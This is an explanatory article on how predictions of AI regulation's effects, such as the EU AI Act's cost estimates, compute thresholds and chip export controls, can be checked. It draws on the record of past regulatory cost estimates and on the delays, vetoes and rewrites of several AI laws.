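# Predicted and observed effects of AI regulation

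## What an impact prediction says and how it can be checked

When a government proposes a rule for artificial intelligence, people inside and outside the government predict how many AI systems or companies it will cover, what it will cost them, and whether it will reduce the harm that prompted it. Predictions made before the rule takes effect are called ex ante predictions, and later measurements of what the rule caused are called ex post evidence. Governments usually publish their own predictions in an impact assessment, the official document that estimates the costs and benefits of a proposed rule. *Evaluating Regulatory Impact Analyses* (Harrington and Morgenstern, 2004) reports that the United States has required one for every major federal regulation since 1981. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, publishes them with its larger proposals.

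When the European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, it estimated in its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) that complying with the rules for "high-risk" AI would cost a total of €100 million to €500 million by 2025. Those rules did not yet apply in 2025. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, the first of them will apply in December 2027, so nobody can yet say whether the estimate was accurate.

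### Four regimes

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission's page *AI Act* lists four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of the internet for facial images. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025, and the ninth, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, took effect in December 2026. The Act's main requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts CVs or scores loan applicants, and safety components in products such as surgical robots. These requirements cover data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Limited-risk systems are subject to disclosure rules; for example, users must be told when they are dealing with a chatbot. The remaining systems, which are the majority, are subject to almost no requirements.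 The Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks, separately from the systems that companies build on them.

The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. It governs the processing of personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. An organisation needs a legal basis, such as consent, to collect or use such data, and in many cases has to hand over or delete a person's data on request. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The GDPR is a data protection law rather than an AI law, but much of the data companies use to train AI is personal, and researchers have had more than eight years to measure the regulation's effects.

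In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export the most advanced AI chips, and equipment for making advanced chips, to China. It defined the restricted chips by technical performance, so chips just below the limits could still be sold freely. It has redrawn the limits several times, first in October 2023. The rules reduce the sales of companies, many of them American, whose behaviour the US government is not trying to change.

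Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies to the model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and since August 2025 the developer of such a model has had to notify the Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and California adopted the same threshold in a state law that September. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, defends such thresholds as a first filter, arguing that developers can measure compute early in a model's life and outsiders can verify it. The paper also says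 that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and should not by itself determine which safety measures a developer must take.

### Who predicts, and with what interest

Most of the people who predict the effects of these rules have a stake in them. A government that has drafted a rule wants it to look affordable. Harrington and Morgenstern, economists at the research institute Resources for the Future, write that this can affect the estimates because the analysis often starts only after officials have picked their preferred option, and the analyst then comes under pressure not to deliver bad news about it. But a low figure does not always help officials. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson 2011) reports the argument that a regulator whose rule will pass its cost-benefit test anyway has little reason to estimate carefully, and some reason to avoid a low figure that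 would inflame the industry's opposition.

Simpson, an economist at the US Environmental Protection Agency, expects industry groups to overstate the cost of a rule because a high estimate is an argument for weakening or dropping it. Advocates of a rule have the opposite incentive, to play down its costs and promise large benefits. Harrington and Morgenstern observe that opponents of regulation complain that governments underestimate costs, while supporters complain that governments overestimate them.

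Academic researchers usually have less at stake in the rule itself, though a large effect is easier to publish than a null result. Forecasters who compete on accuracy perhaps have the least incentive to skew a prediction. But they need questions with a definite answer by a set date, so they are more likely to forecast whether a law will start on time than whether it will make hiring fairer. A predictor's motive gives the reader a first guess at the direction of any error, though it does not make the prediction wrong.

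### The parts of a prediction

A headline figure like the Commission's rests on several smaller predictions, and a full impact prediction has six parts:

1. The rule takes effect, in the expected form and on the expected date.
2. It covers a certain number of AI systems, models or firms. This is its coverage.
3. Compliance costs a certain amount for each of them.
4. Firms respond, for instance by complying, by withdrawing a product or by investing elsewhere.
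5. The targets of the rule adapt. A developer keeps a training run just under a threshold, or a Chinese buyer replaces an imported chip with a domestic one (substitution).
6. Benefits follow, such as fewer discriminatory decisions or a slower military rival.

The second and third parts are multiplied together. Simpson notes that analysts often estimate a rule's total cost by multiplying the cost per unit by the number of units affected, without knowing either number exactly. Many also deduct a business-as-usual factor, the share of the requirements that firms would meet without the rule. In an invented example, if a rule affects 2,000 systems at €10,000 each and the business-as-usual factor is 40%, the estimated cost is 2,000 × €10,000 × 0.6 = €12 million.

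Suppose the rule actually covers 1,000 systems and costs €20,000 for each, with the same deduction. The total is again €12 million, which matches the prediction even though both of its main inputs were off by a factor of two. A forecaster who reused either input for the next rule would make a large error, which is the main reason to check the parts separately where the evidence allows it. The parts also depend on one another in order, so if the rule never takes effect, nobody learns whether the other five were right.

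### Fixing the claim

Harrington and Morgenstern use the term "outcome test" for a comparison of predicted and actual results. In their "content test", a reviewer checks only whether the impact assessment contains what the guidelines require, so an assessment can pass even if its predictions turn out to be wrong.

Testing a prediction against outcomes starts with writing down which quantity it was about, for whom, and by what date. This can be difficult. In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation (2021), a think tank, published a cost estimate for the AI Act far above the Commission's, but the two estimates covered different things. Ben Mueller, who wrote the think tank's study, had counted the cost of a quality management system. Commission staff left it out because, they said, most companies making AI systems already had one. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) records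 both positions. CEPS (2021), a Brussels research institute whose researchers had worked on the Commission's cost study, added that the think tank had apparently charged the cost to all AI systems instead of only the high-risk ones. Because of these differences, no single measurement could settle which figure was closer.

Some statements are too vague to check. For example, the European Union's legislators wrote in the Omnibus that delays in preparing standards and national authorities had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected", but they gave no figure for either the actual or the expected burden.

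### Choosing a counterfactual

An impact prediction also needs a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the rule. If investment in AI start-ups falls after a law takes effect, the cause may be the law or a rise in interest rates. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so analysts have to estimate it. They often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a regulated group with the change in a similar unregulated group.

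Suppose one country introduces an AI rule and a similar neighbour does not. The invented figures below are the numbers of AI start-ups that receive funding in each country.

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulated country | 200 | 210 | +10 |
| Unregulated neighbour | 100 | 130 | +30 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −20 |

Difference-in-differences uses the neighbour's gain of 30 start-ups to estimate what the regulated country would have gained without the rule. The regulated country started with 200, so the counterfactual is 230 start-ups. It actually had 210, so the estimated effect of the rule is 210 − 230 = −20. Someone who looked only at the regulated country would see a gain of ten start-ups and miss this estimated loss. The countries' different starting levels do not matter because the method uses only the changes.

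*MSE-Optimal Difference-in-Differences Estimator* (2026) lists three assumptions behind this arithmetic, and AI rules put all of them under strain.

The first is parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed alike without the rule. "Alike" could mean by the same number or by the same percentage. The neighbour gained 30 start-ups, which is also a gain of 30%. If the regulated country would have grown by the same percentage, it would have reached 260, and the effect is −50. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) warns of the same problem, that trends which are parallel in a quantity need not be parallel in its logarithm. Two years of data cannot show which version is right, but data from more years before the rule can help by showing which one held then.

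The method also assumes no anticipation, meaning that nobody responds to the rule before it applies. Firms had two years between the GDPR's adoption and its application, and some presumably began adapting during that time. If investors in the example had already held back in the "before" year, so that 200 start-ups received funding instead of 220, the counterfactual rises to 250 and the true effect is −40. *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (2025) shows that the estimate is off by exactly the size of this early reaction.

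The last assumption is that the rule does not affect the comparison group. Suppose that ten of the neighbour's new start-ups moved there to escape the rule. Without the rule, the neighbour would have reached 120 start-ups and the regulated country 220. The regulated country has therefore lost ten start-ups, but the method estimates a loss of twenty because it counts each departure twice, as a loss for the regulated country and as growth in the neighbour.

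Some predictions have no comparison group. Researchers studying the export controls, for example, cannot observe a China that kept its access to American chips. They have to use earlier trends or a model of the market to estimate what would have happened without the controls, so their conclusions depend more on their assumptions.

### Measuring and comparing

Outcomes can be hard to measure, and costs are harder than most. Harrington and Morgenstern point out that an ex post cost study needs the actual spending of the regulated companies, which is often confidential, and that one expense can serve several purposes. Their example is electronic fuel injection, which spread through the American car industry in the 1980s. It helped manufacturers meet pollution limits, but fuel-economy rules or competition might have led them to adopt it anyway, and decades later economists still disagreed about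 how much of its cost to attribute to the pollution limits. The same problem arises when an AI company documents its training data, if the AI Act, the GDPR and its customers all require it to.

Once there is a predicted and an observed number, the simplest measure of error is their ratio, predicted divided by observed. The natural logarithm of the ratio is often more useful:

- Predicted €200 million, observed €100 million: ratio 2, logarithm +0.69.
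- Predicted €50 million, observed €100 million: ratio 0.5, logarithm −0.69.

Both predictions miss by a factor of two, so their log errors are the same size. Their percentage errors differ, because the first is 100% too high and the second is 50% too low. A log error of zero means an exact prediction, a positive value an overestimate and a negative value an underestimate. When quantities multiply, their log errors add. In the earlier example, the predictor overestimated coverage (+0.69) and underestimated the cost per system (−0.69), so the error for the total is zero even though both estimates were wrong.

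Averaging the plain ratio over many predictions can make an unbiased predictor appear to overestimate. Simpson gives the example of a rule that is equally likely to cost 50 or 150. The best prediction is 100, which is right on average, but the ratio is 2 if the rule costs 50 and 0.67 if it costs 150. The average ratio is therefore 1.33, an apparent overestimate of a third. Logarithms reduce this distortion but don't remove it. Their average here is 0.14, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.15. Morley, Brito and Welling (2018), in *Measures of model performance based on the log accuracy ratio*, based their accuracy measure on the median absolute value of the logarithm, so that a few very large errors cannot dominate the result.

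Neither version works when the observed number is zero. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) scores language models' predictions of how many students complete university programmes. The true count was zero in 209 of 608 cases, so the paper adds one to both the predicted and observed numbers. This is harmless for large counts, but it changes the result substantially for a rule that covers three models or none. In such cases, it is clearer to give the two numbers themselves.

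### Four verdicts

A check ends in one of four verdicts. A prediction is borne out if the observed value falls within the predicted range, or close to the predicted figure if there was no range. How close it must be is a matter of convention. Simpson reports that a well-known comparison from 2000, by Harrington, Morgenstern and Peter Nelson, counted estimates within 25% of the observed cost as accurate. A prediction is wrong if the evidence puts the outcome clearly outside those limits or in the opposite direction. It is overtaken if the rule changed before anyone could test the prediction. It is unmeasured if the rule took effect as expected but nobody has collected good enough evidence to decide.

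The Commission's cost figure for 2025 counts as overtaken because it was conditional on the rules being in operation, and they were not. One could instead call it wrong, since companies cannot have spent €100 million on complying with requirements that did not apply, though some probably spent money on preparing. The assumption that the rules would be in operation by 2025 was also a prediction, and it was wrong.

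## How accurate cost predictions have been for older regulation

The AI Act's cost estimates remain untested, but economists have compared predicted and actual costs for environmental and workplace-safety rules since 1980. These rules could serve as a reference class, a set of similar past cases used as the starting point for a forecast. Governments overestimated their costs more often than they underestimated them. Economists disagree about whether this means official estimates are biased, partly because they have studied so few rules.

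### What the comparisons found

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) examined 28 rules, most from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). It compared the agency's cost estimate for each rule with a later study of the actual cost, usually by an independent researcher. Allowing a 25% margin of error, it found that agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated that of three.

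The working-paper version, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson's *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), covers 25 rules. It classifies the estimates of total cost as too high for 12 rules, too low for two and accurate for five. The economists could not classify the other six. The six underestimates mentioned in the abstract are of cost per unit, according to the results table.

The Office of Management and Budget's *2005 Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulations* (2005) found a more even split. The office, which reviews federal rules for the White House, had usable data on 40 rules. According to Simpson, nine of the report's case studies came from Harrington and colleagues, so the two samples overlap.

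Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, summarised nine newer case studies containing 34 comparisons. Twelve were about cost, with ten overestimates and two underestimates. The other 22 concerned benefits or effectiveness, with ten overestimates, six underestimates and six accurate predictions. Morgenstern calls this a slight tendency to overestimate both. The ten-to-two split on cost is weaker evidence of overestimation than it may look, because the ten overestimates come from only three case studies. Five concern efficiency standards for household appliances, which a single team studied, and four concern the same water-treatment loan programme in four states.

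*A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) is mainly about why cost estimates go wrong. Fraas and colleagues reviewed 28 published studies of 13 significant EPA rules, and could tell whether EPA's estimate of total cost was too high, too low or about right for only three. EPA probably overestimated the cost of two. Its estimate for the third, the early years of a sulphur dioxide trading programme, was about right. EPA predicted $700 million to $1.5 billion a year, and researchers later put the cost at $700 million to $900 million. The paper draws no general conclusion about whether EPA's estimates are too high.

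The European comparisons are smaller. Simpson describes two studies from 2006. In one, which covered five EU environmental measures, four of the predictions were at least twice the actual cost. The other was a British study of eight rules. Dutch predictions from 1989 were unusually accurate. For eight environmental regulations, they totaled slightly over €12 billion, 13% more than the actual cost.

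| Comparison | Cost estimates | Too high | Too low | Accurate or unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harrington and colleagues, 2000 | 28 | 14 | 3 | 11 |
| Office of Management and Budget | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| British rules | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| EU environmental measures | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Morgenstern | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Fraas and colleagues | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

These are mostly government estimates. Industry estimates have been further off. Simpson cites Hart Hodges's 1997 study of 12 rules, which focused on estimates from the affected industries. All 12 estimates were too high, and 11 were more than double the later cost.

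### Why the total can be wrong when the unit cost is right

Harrington and colleagues looked separately at unit costs, such as the cost per plant or per ton of pollution removed, and found no clear bias in EPA's or OSHA's estimates. In the 1999 version, EPA's unit cost estimates were too high for three rules, too low for four and accurate for four. The agencies' total cost estimates were too high mainly because they overestimated how much pollution or exposure their rules would remove. OSHA overestimated this reduction for five of eight rules and underestimated it for none.

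For its 1972 asbestos rule, OSHA got the unit cost right but overestimated workers' exposure to asbestos, so it overestimated how much firms would have to do. In a hypothetical example, an agency expects 1,000 plants to spend $50,000 each, for a total of $50 million. If 400 of the plants already meet the standard, the total is $30 million, and the prediction is 67% too high even though the cost per plant is right. The benefits are also smaller than predicted, because the rule changes nothing at those 400 plants.

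Whether a cost prediction looks accurate also depends on the unit used. Harrington and colleagues give the example of 100 plants that are each predicted to spend $200,000 to cut their daily emissions from 100 units to 25. If the plants had actually started at 50 units, the cost per plant and the total of $20 million would match the prediction, but the cost per unit of pollution removed would be $8,000 instead of about $2,700, because each plant would remove 25 units rather than 75.

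### Where the errors come from

For 10 of the 13 rules they studied, Fraas and colleagues found that firms had complied differently from how EPA expected. The most common cause they identified, for eight rules, was a wrong baseline, meaning that EPA had misjudged what would happen without the rule. With sulphur dioxide, for example, railway deregulation made it cheaper to send low-sulphur coal to power stations in the eastern United States. According to Harrington and colleagues, this and other developments unrelated to the sulphur rules cut emissions by about two million tons, which the cost estimates had not accounted for.

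OSHA's ergonomics rule of 2000 is an even clearer example of a baseline error. OSHA predicted that the rule would reduce work-related muscle and joint disorders from about 647,000 to 517,000 after ten years. Congress overturned the rule in 2001, but the number still fell to about 435,000 by 2003. The Office of Management and Budget suggests that compensation costs and lost productivity already gave employers reason to prevent injuries. If the rule had survived, the whole decline would have looked like its effect in a before-and-after comparison. The same mistake in a cost estimate for an AI rule would make the business-as-usual factor too low.

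Incomplete compliance also makes rules look cheaper than they are. After OSHA's 1976 standard for coke ovens, the industry spent far less than the agency had predicted, mainly because firms did not fully comply. The cost per unit was higher than predicted. Under a rule on lead, employers spent less than expected because they relied on respirators and other protective gear instead of the engineering controls in OSHA's cost estimate. Harrington and colleagues report that lead levels in the plants' air remained extremely high for years.

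New technology has often lowered the cost of complying with rules. Within a year of OSHA's rule on vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastic, industry had introduced a "stripping" process that reduced workers' exposure, and direct costs came to only 20–25% of the estimate. Agencies seem especially likely to miss such savings when a rule uses fees or tradable permits, which let firms choose the cheapest method. Harrington and colleagues found that costs had been overestimated for seven of eight such rules. They also point out that delay gives firms time to innovate. If a rule is postponed after protests and then costs less than predicted, the estimate may still have been right for the original date. This could make it harder to judge cost estimates for the AI Act's postponed requirements.

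Regulators can also underestimate costs by counting on innovation that doesn't happen. EPA expected producers to make large amounts of ethanol from grasses and farm waste under its 2010 renewable fuel standard, but they did not. Morgenstern reports that in 2013 the price of the credits fuel companies needed exceeded EPA's estimate by as much as 1,400%. That price is an upper limit on the rule's cost.

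Sometimes a rule changes after the agency has estimated its cost. EPA's 1992 estimate for a vehicle inspection programme assumed that it would cover 56 million vehicles nationwide. In 1995, under political pressure, the agency gave states more options, and by 1999 only four states had introduced the programme. Rules also change during drafting. Harrington and colleagues cite a study in which all 12 rules became cheaper before they were final, and they suspect that agencies often don't update the cost estimate. Later changes can also raise costs. Governments sped up the phase-out of CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, and Fraas and colleagues think this partly explains why EPA's 1988 analysis underestimated the cost.

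Agencies may also report a maximum cost as if it were the expected one. Many US pollution laws require EPA to base its limits on available technology, and the agency then uses the price of that technology in its estimate. Firms can usually comply however they like, so they will choose the priced technology only if nothing cheaper works. When EPA regulated emissions from car painting in 2004, it assumed that most plants would install expensive equipment to clean their exhaust air, although it acknowledged that changing the paint would be cheaper. Fraas and colleagues report that most of the firms that researchers later surveyed had changed the paint.

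Finally, firms have a strong reason to complain about an estimate that is too low and little reason to correct one that is too high. Harrington and colleagues think this pushes official estimates upward. They contrast regulation with public construction and defence projects, where the agency and its contractors both want the project to go ahead and costs usually exceed the estimates.

### Do more overestimates mean biased estimates?

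Simpson argues that the evidence does not establish that cost predictions are biased. In statistics, an estimate is unbiased if it is right on average, and neither of the usual measures tests this.

One measure is the average ratio of predicted to actual cost. This average can exceed one even when predictions are unbiased, as in the earlier example of a rule that costs 50 or 150. It can also exceed one when the government underestimated the total cost. Suppose a government predicts €100 million for each of two rules, and one costs €50 million while the other costs €200 million. The ratios are 2 and 0.5, so their average is 1.25, which looks like an overestimate of 25%. But the government predicted €200 million in total, and the rules cost €250 million.

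Counting overestimates can also mislead because an unbiased prediction can be too high most of the time. If a rule has an 80% chance of costing €50 million and a 20% chance of costing €300 million, the unbiased prediction is the average, €100 million, which will be too high four times out of five. Simpson gives reasons to expect compliance costs to be lopsided like this. One is that total cost is the product of two uncertain numbers, unit cost and quantity. If each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, about 60% of the products fall below the average.

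Simpson then tested for bias using 18 rules with figures for both predicted and actual total cost. Eight were Dutch and only one came from EPA. If estimates are unbiased, a straight line relating predicted to actual costs should have a slope of one and pass through zero. The fitted line had a slope of 0.948 (standard error 0.084) and passed close enough to zero that Simpson could not reject the hypothesis of no bias. In the later journal version, Simpson warns that such a result from limited and noisy data is not a strong argument that the estimates are unbiased. Many of the estimates were certainly inaccurate, ranging from about a fifth of the actual cost to 11 times as much.

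If lopsided costs explain the pattern, a few large underestimates should balance the many overestimates. Harrington and colleagues did not find them in 1999. Agencies had underestimated the total cost of only two rules, both fairly small, and overestimates were more common among the larger rules. Still, 25 rules may be too few to include a rare, very expensive surprise like the renewable fuel standard. Agencies probably have a modest tendency to overestimate costs, but the evidence is too thin to justify dividing every official estimate by a fixed number.

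### Which rules get reviewed

Researchers can study only rules for which they can find data. Between 1981 and 2004, the Office of Management and Budget reviewed 190 major rules with costs or benefits of more than $100 million a year to the private sector or to state and local governments. As far as it knew, nobody had checked the actual results of most of them. Power stations report unusually detailed data, and 11 of the 28 studies that Fraas and colleagues reviewed are about the sulphur dioxide trading programme.

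Rules with fees or tradable permits are also overrepresented. They account for eight of the 25 rules in the 1999 version of Harrington and colleagues' work but a tiny fraction of all regulation. Harrington and colleagues admit that economists have a "proprietary interest" in such rules. Their overrepresentation does not fully explain why overestimates are more common, since the other 17 rules still include eight overestimates of total cost and two underestimates. Morgenstern reports that the newer project first tried to reduce selection bias by examining whole classes of rules, but the data were inadequate, so it chose among researchers' proposals instead.

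*Ex-post review of EU legislation* (European Court of Auditors, 2018) examined the EU's system for reviewing its laws. It covered 133 reviews from 2013 to 2016, only 49 of which were full evaluations or "fitness checks". It found that 29 of 102 laws had no clause requiring member states to monitor the results, and that the Commission did not always use past reviews when it prepared new impact assessments. The audit did not compare predicted with actual costs. The European Court of Auditors' work programme for 2026 includes a report on the regulatory burden on businesses.

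The auditors also cite Commission guidance that an evaluation normally needs at least three full years of data. By that standard, the AI Act's high-risk rules could be evaluated in December 2030 at the earliest.

### How far AI rules resemble these rules

Errors in quantity and baseline can affect cost estimates for the AI Act just as they affected EPA's. The number of regulated systems may be even harder to predict than the number of coke ovens, because whether software counts as a high-risk AI system depends on its purpose and on how authorities interpret the law. Much of the cost is likely to be staff time for documentation and testing, so savings from better pollution equipment are weak evidence of how costs will change. Baselines will also go out of date sooner because AI changes quickly.

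A larger difference is in what counts as a cost. Most of these comparisons cover direct spending on compliance. Harrington and colleagues left out discouraged investment and slower innovation because nobody could measure them for individual rules. They note that people who think governments underestimate costs often have these indirect effects in mind, and they cite models of the US economy in which the long-run cost of regulation is 30–50% higher than direct spending. Many of the predicted losses from the GDPR and the chip export controls are indirect, such as start-ups that do not get funding or chips that a company can no longer sell. Agencies often overestimated the cost of filters and scrubbers, but that is little reason to think that predictions of these indirect losses are too high.

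## Whether and when the rules take effect

Economists can measure the cost of a rule only if it took effect, so nearly all the older comparisons concern rules that did. Since 2023, however, governments and legislators have postponed, rewritten, vetoed or revoked several of the best-known AI rules, in two cases less than a week before companies had to comply. Yet forecasters usually assume that a rule will apply as drafted and on schedule when they estimate what it will cost or achieve, as the Commission did in its 2021 estimate for the AI Act.

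### The AI Act's high-risk rules

The Act, as adopted in 2024, set two compliance dates for high-risk AI systems. Stand-alone systems, such as software that sorts CVs, had to comply from 2 August 2026. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, had until 2 August 2027. Companies were supposed to get guidelines and technical standards before these dates to help them comply, but both came late.

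The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines explaining which systems count as high-risk by 2 February 2026, six months before the rules for those systems were originally due to apply. The Commission published a draft on 19 May, which would have left companies 75 days to prepare.

The standards matter because the Act's requirements are general, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy with no number given. A harmonised standard turns such a requirement into specific procedures, and the law presumes that a company following the standard complies. Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports that the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to produce these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The first standard, on quality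 management systems, came out in October 2026, two months after the high-risk rules were originally due to apply. The others were still in development.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other compliance tools, but set a latest possible start date. The final law dropped this link and fixed the dates at 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for products, delays of 16 and 12 months.

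The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the August deadline. Until then, companies were legally bound by that deadline, even though it would probably change. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had reached agreement on 7 May. The Parliament approved the Omnibus in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release, and the Council followed on 29 June. Legislators had separated the AI amendments from a larger package and fast-tracked them to beat the deadline, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case.

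A delay like this can make a cost prediction much too high even if the estimated cost per year is right. Suppose that in 2024 someone predicted the running costs of compliance for stand-alone systems up to the end of 2028. The prediction would have covered 29 months, but the rules will now apply for only 13 of them. If companies spend nothing before the rules apply, the prediction will be 2.2 times the actual cost.

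The Omnibus also changed what the rules cover. White & Case reports that software which only assists users or optimises performance no longer automatically counts as a "safety component" if its failure creates no health or safety risk. Legislators also removed machinery from the Act's direct scope and left the Commission to write AI requirements under the separate machinery law. Earlier predictions of the Act's coverage were therefore based on a somewhat different law.

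### Reasons for the delay and objections to it

The Parliament said it postponed the rules to prevent legal uncertainty. A company can comply without a harmonised standard, but it then has to work out for itself what the Act requires and risk an authority disagreeing. Some member states had also been late to name the authorities that would enforce the rules.

In *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, objected that the Commission had proposed substantive changes without a full impact assessment. It said the Commission had estimated what companies would save but had not examined the risks of delay for the people the high-risk rules are meant to protect. The EU's data protection authorities had raised a similar concern about fundamental rights. The think tank also said that companies that had prepared for August 2026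 had probably spent money on compliance and might have to spend more to adjust. Industry representatives, however, had pushed for even later dates.

Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who considers the Act too demanding, made the opposite complaint in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), calling the changes "more cosmetic than real". She wrote that Brussels had only given itself more time. The law firm White & Case likewise told clients that the extension does not materially reduce their work.

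The missing standards are a good argument for some delay, since companies would otherwise have had to build compliance systems and perhaps rebuild them a year later. They are a weaker argument for these particular dates, because nobody knows whether the remaining standards will be ready in time for companies to use them by December 2027. The final law fixed the dates, so a further postponement would need another amendment. The industry could ask for one when the Commission completes the "digital fitness check", a review of all its digital rules planned to finish in early 2027. December 2027 is the best single guess for when the first high-risk rules will apply, but a forecast should leave some probability for a later date.

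Other parts of the Act did start on schedule, including the first eight bans. CMS (2026), another law firm, confirms that the rules for general-purpose AI models did too. Neither the bans nor these rules had to wait for harmonised standards. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, and instead pointed developers to a code of practice. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act and its new transparency rules on 2 August 2026. The one exception was for generative AI systems already on the market, which had until 2 December to start marking their output as artificial.

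### The American measures

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to make developers of the largest models report on their training runs and safety tests. The department began requiring reports in January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reporting, but it had not finished that rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A prediction of the reporting requirement's effects over five years would have failed even though the requirement started on time, because it lasted only about a year.

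The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last days in office. The rule would have extended the licence requirement for advanced AI chips to the whole world, with few restrictions for close allies and limits on the quantity that most other countries could buy. Companies were due to comply with most of it from 15 May, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The department argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with the countries subject to the quantity limits.

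California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, to take effect in January 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million, and to be able to shut those models down. Newsom objected that it covered only the largest models, when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous.

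The Colorado AI Act, signed in May 2024, was the closest American counterpart to the EU's high-risk rules. It would have required companies to run risk-management programmes and assess the impact of high-risk systems every year. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* gives its original start date as February 2026, which legislators later moved to 30 June 2026. Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists* (2026) describes a constitutional challenge involving Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department, and a federal court's stay of enforcement in April. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, so the original Act never took effect.

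The new law is narrower. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job or a loan. Companies must tell people that they use such a tool, explain unfavourable decisions and let people correct wrong data. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay it, but Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave that date on 20 November.

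Colorado's Department of Law published draft rules for the new law in October 2026. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the obligations start no earlier than twelve months after the final rules appear. The department had offered only a statement that the attorney general would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw also complained that the department had published no estimate of compliance costs. If that is correct, there will be no official prediction to compare with actual costs once the law applies.

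Delays in one place may encourage delays in another. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the EU's agreement to postpone its rules and the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws among the developments behind Colorado's rewrite. The EU agreement came only a week before Polis signed the new law, so it cannot have done much to start the process. But the Commission's proposal had been public for six months and may have made a retreat easier to defend.

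### In force but little obeyed

A rule can also take effect but change very little. New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" has to commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

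The law's start date was also delayed. The city council passed it in November 2021, and it took effect on 1 January 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it. But the department was still writing the detailed rules. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, gave 15 April 2023 as the date from which employers needed audits. Enforcement began on 5 July.

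Local Law 144 never required companies to prove that their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist", although news reports from that summer, quoted in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), said they would have to. An audit compares the rates at which a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the "impact ratio" for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the law sets no minimum. Its designers relied on publicity, expecting that applicants could avoid biased tools and employers would prefer fairer ones.

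For that to work, employers have to publish their audits. In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked what the students found and wrote to the employers in case the search had missed anything. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

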